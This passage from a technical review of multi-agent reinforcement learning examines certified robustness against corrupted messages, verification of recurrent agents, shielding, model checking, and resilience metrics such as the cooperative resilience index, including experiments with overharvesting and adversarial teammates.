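The guaranteed rewards also lack a stated confidence level for the whole episode. The tree search tests each agent at the 1 per cent significance level at every node and does not correct for the number of tests. A strict correction would reduce the radius only slightly here. At a noise level of 0.1, a radius of 0.0384 means that the chosen action had a probability of at least about 65 per cent. With 10,000 samples, tightening each test from 1 per cent to 0.005 per cent, enough for 200 tests, would shrink that radius by about 0.002.

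### Guarantees about messages

Smoothing covers small changes to observations. A false message can differ greatly from the true one, so certificates for communication usually assume a limit on how many messages are corrupted rather than on how much each one is changed.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) introduced a method based on voting. During training, each agent learns to act on a random subset of $k$ of the messages it receives. When deployed, the agent computes an action for each of many such subsets and takes the majority choice, or the median if actions are continuous.

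Suppose an agent receives six messages, one of them false, and takes a vote over all 15 possible pairs. Ten pairs are honest, meaning they leave out the false message, so they hold a majority. With two false messages, only 6 of the 15 pairs are honest and the guarantee fails. If the agent used one message per vote, four of the six votes would still be honest, but each would be based on less information. The honest votes also have to agree well enough, since false votes can win if the honest ones split.

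*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) extends guarantees to another part of communication, the recommendations agents send one another as they repeatedly choose among fixed options. Each recommendation comes with a confidence interval for the option's true value, calculated only from verified rewards. The interval remains valid even if an adversary corrupts the unverified feedback that led to the recommendation, so the receiver can ignore options with poor or uncertain values. This is a much simpler problem than controlling robots, because the agents' choices don't change the situation they face next.

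*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with corrupted messages during training. Agents relay information through neighbours, compare the redundant copies and keep the reliable ones. If the network has enough redundant paths and the learned functions are linear, training provably converges to the same result as it would without an attack. The proof does not bound how the trained team performs in new conditions.

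Researchers also use the word "verifier" for tools that give no guarantee. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) trains a separate network to screen out each of three types of manipulated message. On a StarCraft map with 90 per cent of packets lost, the screening restored the team's performance, even in conditions outside its training such as hijacked agents. This is good experimental evidence, but it provides no bound for a fourth type of manipulation. Formal guarantees are also difficult to apply in real networks. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) notes that the assumptions behind smoothing rarely hold from end to end in wireless systems, where signals fade and bandwidth changes.

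### Agents with memory

Many team agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state (a list of numbers that summarises the past) from one step to the next. Two agents with the same observation can act differently if their hidden states differ. A verifier therefore has to check the network against every hidden state that could occur, known as a feasible history.

Older methods enclose the possible hidden states in a box and check everything inside it. The box also contains states that no sequence of events could produce, so the check can report failures that will never happen. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) prove that computing the exact share of feasible histories that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions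 of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share by sampling.

While the team trains, RNN-ProVe records pairs of world states and hidden states and trains a classifier on them to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given world state. The tester then picks a situation and a forbidden action, draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and runs the agent's network on the rest. The result is the percentage of these remaining hidden states that lead to the forbidden action.

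The error margin $\epsilon$ has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the uncertainty from sampling. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for the last part,

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon_{\text{ver}}^2},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{ver}}$ is the sampling margin and $\delta$ the allowed chance of exceeding it. For $\epsilon_{\text{ver}} = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.0005$, this comes to about 10,400 feasible histories. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

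Marzari and Marchesini could compare the estimate with an exact calculation on small navigation tasks with one agent. On a 4 × 4 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated that 1.42 per cent of feasible histories led to a violation, close to the exact figure of 1.44 per cent. It took 0.03 seconds, compared with 223 seconds for the exact method. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87 per cent, because most of the sampled hidden states could never occur.

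The multi-agent test used BoxPushing, in which two agents have to push a large box at the same time. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The required behaviour was for each agent to push when standing in front of the box. The table gives averages over ten trained teams, at 99 per cent confidence.

| Grid | Hidden states drawn | Judged feasible | Estimated violations | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
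| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 41,061 | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| 20 × 20 | 1,000,000 | 65,027 | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

Both margins are larger than the estimates, so the true shares could be anywhere from 0 to 2.94 per cent on the smaller grid and from 0 to 3.85 per cent on the larger one. The results support an upper limit of a few per cent, but they don't establish that the larger grid is harder.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound on the rate of rare violations because it allows for the widest possible spread in the data. If 3,000 samples contain no violations, it puts the rate below about 2.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while an exact binomial bound gives 0.1 per cent. Using the binomial bound would reduce the sampling part of the margin, but not the part that comes from the classifier. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that extremely rare violations would need very large samples.

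The classifier's part may also be too small, because its measured error applies to new data only if they resemble the data used to measure it. RNN-ProVe measures the error on held-out data from training but then applies the classifier to hidden states drawn from the entire space. On the smaller grid, the classifier rejected about 96 per cent of these candidates.

The percentage gives every feasible history equal weight, whether it occurs every other shift or once a year, so it isn't a failure rate in use either.

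### Permitted moves that collide

RNN-ProVe counts a team violation when at least one agent violates its own constraint. Marzari and Marchesini can therefore check each agent separately, and they report the worst agent's violation percentage. This can understate how often the team fails. If each of two agents fails to push in 1.18 per cent of cases, and they never fail together, the box does not move in 2.36 per cent of cases.

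The definition has a more serious gap. Suppose two warehouse robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell. Each robot's constraint is never to drive into an occupied cell. The cell is empty, so each robot may enter it. Both do, and they collide. Neither robot broke its constraint, so by this definition the team has committed no violation.

BoxPushing avoids the problem because "both agents push" is the same as "agent 1 pushes and agent 2 pushes", so checking each agent separately is enough. The requirement "the robots must not both enter" can't be split this way, because whether one robot's move is safe depends on the other's. Many team requirements have this form, such as avoiding collisions and duplicated work. The survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini lists as an open problem the question of when separate checks are enough for team safety.

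*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) offers a partial answer. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. A rule that permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does would forbid both agents from choosing 1. This prevents (1, 1) but also rules out (1, 0), which earns the most reward. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

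Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises a contract. Together, the promises must imply the team's safety requirement. A program then looks for a set of situations in which every combination of permitted actions keeps the promises and leads to another situation in the set. If the set includes the starting situation, the contract is safe. While the team runs, a filter called a shield removes any action that would break the agent's promise. The agents need no central controller, because the program has already checked all the combinations.

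In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The holders are guaranteed to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, and the runner's shield lets it through only because of this guarantee. For the safety requirements chosen in three environments, including the warehouse benchmark, no set of independent shields existed. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390.

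The guarantee assumes that the finite model of the environment is accurate and that every agent obeys its shield. If a runner's partner leaves the plate, whether through a fault or on purpose, the runner's route is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

The same problem arises with rewards. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) examines teams that build a new joint policy from stored ones by letting each agent choose its own best action. The new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best stored one if the agents' separate choices together form the best joint action and the stored value estimates are correct for the new joint policy. The first condition fails, for example, when two robots both choose to enter the same empty cell.

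### Model checking a whole team

Probabilistic model checking evaluates joint properties directly. The tester models the environment as a finite set of states with known transition probabilities, as in the *COOL-MC* (2026) workflow for a single agent that plans bridge maintenance. Fixing all the policies turns this model into a Markov chain, and a model checker then calculates the probability of an event such as a collision. Unlike a simulation, the calculation covers every path through the model, so the result has no sampling error.

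*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies model checking to learned agents that take turns. At each state, the program queries the network of the agent whose turn it is and adds only the states that the chosen action can reach. In a game where three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid, each for its own reward, the probability of a collision was 0.36. The resulting Markov chain had 199 states, and the check took 47 seconds.

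The number of states limits the method. Gross also modelled a battle between two Pokémon. The method had not finished on a full battle after 24 hours, but it took 14 seconds on an endgame with about 200 states, in which each Pokémon had 5 health points. It handled more than 100 agents in a very simple game with 100 states, so the number of agents alone doesn't decide whether a check is feasible. Each agent in these experiments saw the full state, unlike the agents in most of the teams discussed so far.

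Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, cover systems of several agents with memory and partial views. They prove that a property holds for everything the environment could do, without assigning probabilities to its behaviour. An algorithm can always determine whether a property holds over a fixed number of steps. For properties that must hold forever, they prove that no algorithm can settle every case, though theirs settles some. Checking even small networks can take a long time. In a single-agent pole-balancing task, two of the four checks on a network with 32 memory units exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

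Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to check a larger communicating team by simplifying it. Three to seven simulated drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and exchange messages from a learned vocabulary. Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network, translated the trees into a model, and checked 18 properties. They then calculated the chance of collision for each pair of drones and added these up. The total is an upper limit on the chance of any collision, provided the figures for the pairs are correct. For five drones it was 0.3 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent, and the team met 16 of the 18 properties. The check took 52 minutes.

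The 0.3 per cent applies to the trees, which chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal prove a limit on how much this can matter. If the trees have a collision probability $\hat{p}$, disagree with the networks at a rate $\varepsilon$, and run for $H$ steps, the networks' collision probability is at most

$$\hat{p} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2 .$$

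A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, as they acknowledge.

The figures for each pair are also estimates, because Farooq and Iqbal modelled the remaining drones from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. The 1.68 points alone exceed the 1 per cent threshold, before adding the estimated collision probability of 0.41 per cent, so Farooq and Iqbal are wrong to write that the total is well below the threshold.

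The best evidence about the networks comes from a simulation that Farooq and Iqbal ran to check their method. Drones controlled by the five-drone networks collided in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 episodes. If that means exactly 20 episodes, and the episodes were independent, the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound meets the 1 per cent requirement and applies to the networks themselves, provided that the drones start in random positions, as they did in the simulation. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results.

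## Measuring a team's loss and recovery

A certificate may guarantee that a team delivers at least 12 parcels in a disturbed shift, but it doesn't show how the team loses the rest. Suppose a shift lasts ten hours and two teams each normally deliver two parcels an hour. After two hours, the same fault hits both. Team A stops completely for three hours and then works normally again. Team B slows to 1.25 parcels an hour for the rest of the shift.

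| Invented figures | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered in the shift | 14 | 14 |
| Lowest hourly rate | 0 | 1.25 |
| Time below the normal rate | 3 hours | 8 hours, and continuing |
| Parcels in the next shift | 20 | 12.5 |

If each parcel earns the same reward, the two teams have the same undiscounted return. But a hospital that needs some medicine every hour would prefer Team B, while a warehouse that counts weekly totals would prefer Team A.

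Engineers plot performance before, during and after a disruption as a resilience curve. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) reviews the usual measures of this curve: how fast performance falls, how far it falls, how long it stays down, how fast it recovers, and the total area lost. Teams A and B lose the same area, six parcels, but differ in depth, duration and recovery.

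These measures depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between stages. If 60 per cent of the normal rate counts as acceptable, Team B was never disrupted. Strzoda and colleagues trained classifiers to find the stages automatically, using simulated wireless networks in which they switched off one to three of four transmitters. With the best models, the error in the overall resilience scores was 0.35 to 0.82 per cent on the networks and 1.65 to 9.56 per cent on a simulated airport in bad weather, which was not in the training data. Automatic boundaries make the scores repeatable. However, the networks always returned to their old performance, so the classifiers learned a single label for the time before a disruption and the time after recovery. They have no label for a team that settles at a lower level, as Team B does.

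### Return from a disturbed state

Robustness describes the hours in which the fault is present. For the time afterwards, Li and colleagues define resilience as the return that a team collects from a disturbed state once the disturbance has ended:

$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big].$$

Here $s_u$ is a state that the perturbation $u$ has put the team in, and no perturbation acts while the team collects these rewards. Li and colleagues measure this by letting a perturbation act on a trained team and then starting a new episode from the state the team has reached.

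They describe two pairs of simulated quadrotors, which show that a team can have one property without the other. In one task, each quadrotor had its own goal, and an attack added small errors to what both observed. The team was resilient, since the quadrotors flew to their goals about as well as an undisturbed pair once the attack stopped. But it was not robust, because during the attack they reached the right area and kept drifting off the exact spot.

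In the other task, two quadrotors shared a goal among obstacles, and the disturbance made the obstacles larger and more numerous. The pair still reached the goal, with minor collisions. But when a new episode began from the disturbed state, close to the goal and without the extra obstacles, one quadrotor accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and neither could settle. This team was robust but not resilient. (The appendix prints the headings of the two cases the wrong way round.)

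Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to state aliasing, in which agents fail to distinguish similar-looking situations that need different responses. The pair had always started further away and learned to accelerate smoothly over a longer distance. Nothing was damaged, and the starting position was arguably easier than usual, so the recovery test found the same kind of weakness as a search over the starting states of an undisturbed team. In the wider sweep of 13 perturbations, robustness and resilience were only weakly correlated when disturbances were severe, which is a good reason to measure both.

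This definition makes it hard to compare teams' resilience separately from their robustness, because the states $s_u$ depend on how each team behaved during the disturbance. A team that resists well begins its recovery from a better position, so its resilience score partly measures robustness. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would separate the two. Starting a new episode also appears to clear the memory of agents with recurrent networks. A real robot would still remember the false readings from the fault, and these could mislead it for some time.

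Because this score is also a sum of rewards, it can't show when the team recovered. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a disturbed group as resilient if all its agents return to their optimal policies within a set number of steps and then keep to them for a set minimum time. The second condition excludes a team that briefly returns to its normal level and then falls back. The optimal policies are unknown for most trained teams, but a tester can substitute a performance threshold, such as 1.8 parcels an hour, which the team must reach within two hours of the fault and hold for at least three hours after that. Team A would reach this threshold an hour late, and Team B would never reach it.

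Recovery can also take a lot of extra work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures the extra work an agent does between leaving its normal course and returning to acceptable execution, which distinguishes efficient recoveries from wasteful ones. Two warehouse teams might both be back to normal after an hour, but one might have managed it only because its robots drove twice as far and drained their batteries.

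### The cooperative resilience index

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index that covers both decline and recovery. The paper defines cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when disruptions threaten the group's joint welfare.

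The tester first chooses indicators of the group's welfare, such as the resources left or how equally members share them. For each indicator, runs with the disruption give a performance curve $P(t)$, and runs without it give a reference curve $R(t)$. The reference curve shows the group's ordinary behaviour, which may be far from the best possible.

The tester then marks three times: $t_i$, when the incident occurs; $t_f$, when performance is lowest; and $t_r$, when the group should have stabilised, whether or not it has fully recovered. The decline lasts $\Delta t_f = t_f - t_i$ and the recovery $\Delta t_r = t_r - t_f$. The failure profile $F$ and the recovery profile $G$ compare the areas under the two curves in these periods:

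$$F = \frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}.$$

A value of 1 means that the disruption made no difference to the total for that period. The score for one indicator and one disruption is

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

Suppose a group keeps 60 per cent of its normal performance during a decline of 20 steps and 90 per cent during a recovery of 80 steps. If the incident comes at step 100,

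$$J = \frac{100 + 0.6 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 80}{100 + 20 + 80} = \frac{184}{200} = 0.92 .$$

If the same incident comes at step 0, the score is $84/100 = 0.84$. The group has responded in exactly the same way, but the formula counts every step before the incident as perfect performance. Since the denominator equals $t_r$, the score can also take the form

$$J = 1 - \frac{(1-F)\,\Delta t_f + (1-G)\,\Delta t_r}{t_r}.$$

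The numerator is the loss, here equivalent to 16 steps of normal work, and the denominator is larger when the incident happens later. A team that collapses completely at step 900 and produces nothing for the next 100 steps still scores 0.9. Measuring time from the incident, so that $t_i = 0$, removes the problem.

Even then, a brief collapse and a lasting mild loss can have the same $J$. With the same durations and $t_i = 0$, the score is 0.84 for $F = 0.6$ and $G = 0.9$, for $F = 0.2$ and $G = 1$, and for $F = G = 0.84$. The second group nearly stopped and then recovered at once, while the third never got back to normal. A tester can keep this information by reporting $F$ and $G$ alongside $J$. However, the boundary between the two periods is the single lowest point in performance, so random variation can move it. If performance is still falling when the run ends, there is no recovery period.

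### Combining events and indicators

When several disruptions follow one another, the index rewards groups that cope better with the later ones. For two events with scores $J_1$ and $J_2$, the combined score is

$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big),$$

with 0 and 1 as limits, and the procedure repeats for further events. A group that improves from 0.84 to 0.92 gets $0.88 \times 1.08 = 0.95$, which is higher than either score. A group that declines from 0.92 to 0.84 gets 0.81.

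This step can magnify the timing problem. In the example above, identical responses at steps 0 and 100 scored 0.84 and 0.92. If the clock runs from the start of the episode, two identical incidents at those times would give a combined score of 0.95, and the group would appear to have learned from the first. The 2024 method does not specify whether the clock restarts for each event.

The last step is to take the harmonic mean of all the indicator scores, which pulls the result towards the weakest. If three indicators score 0.9 and the fourth 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.6. Preserving plenty of resources therefore can't easily make up for starving some of the group's members.

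Two later papers keep the time-to-incident term under the name $t_d$: Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, and Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*. Their formulas leave out the step that combines events, although both papers test groups with up to three disruptions. They also define the failure profile as

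$$\int_{t_d}^{t_f} \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}\,dt,$$

and the recovery profile likewise. These integrals already grow with the length of the period, yet the formula for the score multiplies them by that length again. A group that a disruption at step 100 did not affect at all would score 34.5 instead of 1, with periods of 20 and 80 steps. The published scores are mostly below 1, so the calculations probably divided each integral by its duration, and the printed formula omits this.

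An average of ratios can also differ from the 2024 ratio of areas. If the reference is 10 apples at one step and 2 at the next, and the disrupted group has 5 and then 2, the ratio of areas is 7/12, or 0.58, while the average of the two ratios is 0.75. Scores from the different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

The 2025 paper also changed the reference value. The original method compares each group only with its own normal performance. A group that normally delivers 5 parcels and still delivers 5 after a fault scores 1, while one that falls from 20 to 15 scores 0.75. Because the human and language-model groups they were comparing behaved differently even without disruptions, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used one reference value per indicator for all groups, the median of the groups' own medians. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score now mixes ordinary performance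 with resilience, so a group that is ordinarily above the median can score more than 1 even if the disruption hurt it badly.

### Shocks and overharvesters in a shared orchard

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the 2024 index on Commons Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from shared trees. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain on the tree, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. Each agent earns a point for every apple it eats itself, so each has a reason to take too much. One group of agents was trained separately by reinforcement learning, and another was controlled by the language model GPT-4. The four indicators were apples left per agent, trees left per agent, equality of consumption, and hunger.

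In the first set of experiments, a shock removed each apple with a probability of 30, 50 or 70 per cent but always left at least one on each tree. For the trained agents, the shock came at step 250, at steps 50 and 250, or at steps 50, 250 and 400. Resilience generally fell as the shocks became larger or more frequent, and it fell more for the language-model agents.

In one exception, the trained agents scored higher with three mild shocks than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the index, which rewards tolerating successive disruptions better. The agents are unlikely to have learned from the earlier shocks, because their feedforward networks had no memory of previous steps and nothing suggests that training continued during the test. The difference could come from timing, since a third shock changes where the second shock's recovery period ends, or from chance, since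 each curve was an average over only five episodes.

In the second set of experiments, two bots that harvested without restraint joined the trained agents at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. With the language-model agents, they joined in round 10 and stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds. Resilience fell in both groups the longer the bots stayed, but the language-model agents scored higher in all three conditions. In the curves Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues show, the trained agents kept using up apples at the same pace after the bots had left, while the language-model agents moved back towards their normal course.

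A count of apples eaten could miss this difference. The ranking of the two groups is less certain, because the index compared each group with its own undisturbed behaviour and a round is not the same length as a step. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the language-model agents had more apples left.

The size of the shock also directly affects the score. If a shock removes 70 per cent of the apples, the apple indicator falls at once whatever the agents do. To measure the agents' contribution, a tester could restart the orchard from the same damaged state with other policies, including one that stops picking until the trees recover, and compare the results.

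### Training agents on the index

In their 2026 paper, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the index to design rewards. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a small orchard with one tree of 16 apples. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and a shock removed apples at step 500. They ranked the episodes by resilience and fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked episodes. They then trained new agents on a mixture of this reward and the usual points for eating apples.

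The time-to-incident term probably did little harm in these recordings, because every shock came at the same step. However, it compressed the scale, so an indicator that drops to zero at step 500 still scores 0.5 if recovery ends with the episode.

Some learned rewards led to high resilience scores because the agents became so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore chose among reward functions by several criteria, including total consumption and how often agents ate the last apple. An index built largely on preserved resources will favour an idle team unless one of the indicators measures the work the team is supposed to do.

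The chosen agents faced three disruptions in 500 test episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes, far less often than the comparison groups did. They also ate more and kept the orchard alive longer than groups trained with QMIX or PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO builds on.

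The new agents did significantly better on the resilience index than the PPO group, but not significantly better than the QMIX group. The index therefore did not separate the new agents from the QMIX group, even though the two clearly differed in how much they ate and how long their orchards survived. One possible reason is that a group with little to lose can stay close to its own reference.

A larger test with four agents and three trees gave a similar result. It had 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, with one shock at step 300. The table gives means and standard deviations.

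| Training | Resilience index | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward plus own apples | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, own apples only | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random actions | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

A count of collapses is more informative than the resilience index for comparing the two trained groups. Their difference in resilience, 0.075, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09. But the differences in consumption and survival are significant, and the new agents exhausted the orchard in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 50 per cent.

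The 2026 method also assumes that the tester knows the full state and when the disruption began, which the operator of a real team may not know. A classifier like the one by Strzoda and colleagues could estimate the start from the performance curve, but its errors would affect the resilience score.

### A score for stability

In *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) object that robustness tests often record only average reward and ignore measures such as the number of collisions. Their robustness score combines several metrics according to how much each fluctuates when the environment changes.

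The score builds on a conditional form of the coefficient of variation. The ordinary coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, $\sigma/\mu$. Because it has no units, a tester can combine measurements of parcels, seconds and collisions without converting them to a common scale. Li, Ruan and colleagues weight each metric partly by expert judgement and partly by calculating how consistently the metrics rank the strategies. They tested the score on cooperative and competitive games in a robot simulator and report that it measures stability across different settings.

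A stable team isn't necessarily a good one. If a team delivers 20, 18, 16 and 14 parcels under four conditions, its ordinary coefficient of variation is 0.13. A team that delivers 5 parcels under all four has a coefficient of 0, which looks perfect. The ordinary coefficient also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and a good team's mean number of collisions is close to zero. A team with 0.1 collisions per run and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a coefficient of 3, although it hardly ever crashes. Testers who report this kind of score should therefore also report each metric's mean.

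Weights based on agreement between metrics can also undervalue a metric that differs from the rest. If deliveries, speed and energy use all rank the teams in one order and collisions rank them in another, collisions would get the least weight unless the experts corrected the weights, even though collisions may be the only metric with new information.

### What a team-level measure has to record

The 2023 survey reported that the field lacked measures of team robustness. The measures now available have different gaps, and experiments so far suggest that testers need to record six things. The first is the joint outcome, measured in units that matter to the user, such as parcels delivered, collisions or collapses, and recorded alongside the training reward.

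How work is divided among a team's members matters even when all agents share one reward. If two robots deliver 14 parcels after a fault, each may have delivered seven, or one may have delivered all 14. In the second case, the team will deliver nothing if the working robot fails. In the 2025 experiments, equality was slightly lower in groups whose members could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that these groups kept a planted overharvester away from the apples. Counting the overharvester as a member lowers the equality score of a group that defends itself, so the tester should calculate equality among the loyal members separately.

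How the loss changes over time distinguishes Team A from Team B. The tester should also record the regret, which is the avoidable part of the loss, and which members were disturbed, because a team may depend much more on some members than on others.

The table compares the measures on these five points.

| Measure | Joint outcome | Distribution among members | Course over time | Who was disturbed | Avoidable loss |
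|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return during a disturbance | Yes, as reward | No | No | If scored separately | No |
| Return after a disturbance | Yes, as reward | No | Only the total afterwards | If scored separately | No |
| Regret | Yes, as reward | No | No | If scored separately | Yes |
| Recovery within a deadline | Through each agent's policy | Every agent must recover | Yes | No | Partly, since the standard is the optimum |
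| Cooperative resilience index | Yes, through its indicators | If equality is an indicator | In $F$ and $G$, but not in $J$ | No | No |
| Robustness score from variation | Stability, not level | If a metric covers it | No | No | No |

No measure in the table covers all five. Averaging them into a larger index would bring back the problem of weights, so it is better to publish the performance curve for each disturbance and each choice of victim, with the members' shares and an estimate of regret.

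The sixth requirement is an estimate of uncertainty, which depends on how many episodes the tester runs and how many teams the developer trains. At 95 per cent confidence, 6 collapses in 50 episodes of the four-agent orchard are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 24 per cent, and 25 collapses in 50 with a rate of about 36 to 64 per cent. These ranges do not overlap, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the difference. The ranges do not measure how much the result would change if the developer retrained the agents from another random seed.

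Average recovery times can mislead because some episodes end before the team has recovered. Suppose one team recovers within 10 steps in 10 of 50 episodes and never recovers in the other 40, while another always recovers in 30 steps. If the tester averages only the episodes with a recovery, the first team looks at least three times as fast. Reporting the share of episodes in which the team recovers by a fixed deadline avoids this problem, and others can check the result by running new episodes. With a deadline of 40 steps, the first team would score 20 per cent and the second 100 per cent.

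## Experiments with non-cooperative and malicious teammates

A non-cooperative teammate is a team member that does not pursue the team's goal. The overharvesters that researchers placed in the shared orchard are one example. They took too many apples, but they weren't trying to ruin the group. A broken agent or a saboteur in their place would do a different kind of damage, and the rest of the group would need to react differently.

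### Four kinds of bad teammate

In an invented task, robot A works with a partner for ten turns. Each turn, A can carry one parcel alone or try to lift a crate with the partner. A crate counts as three parcels if it goes to the near dock and as two if it goes to the partner's own dock, which is further away. If the partner doesn't help, A delivers nothing that turn. The partner may be bad in one of four ways:

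- A faulty partner tries to help, but its gripper fails at random on half of the turns.
- An unresponsive partner never leaves its charger.
- A self-interested partner earns credit only for crates that reach its own dock, so it helps only with those.
- A malicious partner lifts every crate and then drops it, which destroys stock worth one parcel.

| Partner (invented figures) | A works alone | Crates to the near dock | Crates to the partner's dock |
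|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Faulty | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Unresponsive | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Malicious | 10 | −10 | −10 |

A should keep lifting with a faulty partner, stop waiting for an unresponsive one, offer a self-interested one the dock it prefers, and stay away from a malicious one. If A prepares only for the worst case, it will always work alone, even if sabotage almost never happens, because nothing else guarantees ten parcels. It will then get 20 fewer parcels than it could with a reliable partner and 10 fewer than it could with a self-interested one.

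A short trial loses far fewer parcels. Suppose A tries one crate for the near dock and, if the partner doesn't help, one for the partner's dock. A works alone after two failures or one broken crate. It then delivers 30 parcels with a reliable partner, 18 with a self-interested one, and 8 with an unresponsive or malicious one. The trial loses two parcels in the worst case and gains as many as 20. With a faulty partner, A gives up too soon in a quarter of shifts, because the partner's gripper fails on both of the first two lifts.

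The tests also have to differ. For faults, a tester can draw failures at random at a realistic rate and average the results over many shifts. To test an unresponsive partner, the tester can freeze the partner at different moments and count the turns A wastes. A self-interested partner has to react to A's choice of dock, so the tester needs a partner that learns from its own rewards rather than one that replays recorded actions.

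Only the malicious partner requires an attacker trained against the finished team, and that attacker must be free to behave well for a while. Suppose that dropping the tenth crate destroys stock worth 50 parcels instead of one. A saboteur that drops the first crate leaves the team with 8 parcels, because A then works alone, while one that helps with nine crates and drops the tenth leaves it with 27 − 50 = −23 parcels.

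### A budget of forced actions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, model teammates that mostly behave normally but occasionally act against the team. In their limited policy adversary model, an attacker sees the true state and the actions $a_i^t$ that the agents have chosen, and can force other actions $\hat{a}_i^t$ instead. Over a whole episode it can change at most $K$ of them:

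$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_i^t \neq a_i^t\big] \le K .$$

Without a limit $K$ on how many actions it can change, the attacker could make the team fail completely. The size of $K$ also determines which kind of bad teammate the model describes. In an episode of 100 steps with five agents, an attacker with $K = 8$ can change 8 of the 500 actions, which resembles a few glitches. With $K = 100$, it can control one agent for the whole episode.

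Yuan and colleagues split the attack into two parts. One chooses when to attack and which agent to target, and the other forces that agent to take the action with the lowest estimated value. They prove that, with the team's policies fixed, choosing the victims is a single-agent learning problem whose state includes the remaining attack budget and whose reward is the negative of the team's reward. Standard algorithms can therefore search for a strong attacker. Because a learning attacker may use up its budget too early, they also penalise policies that attack often.

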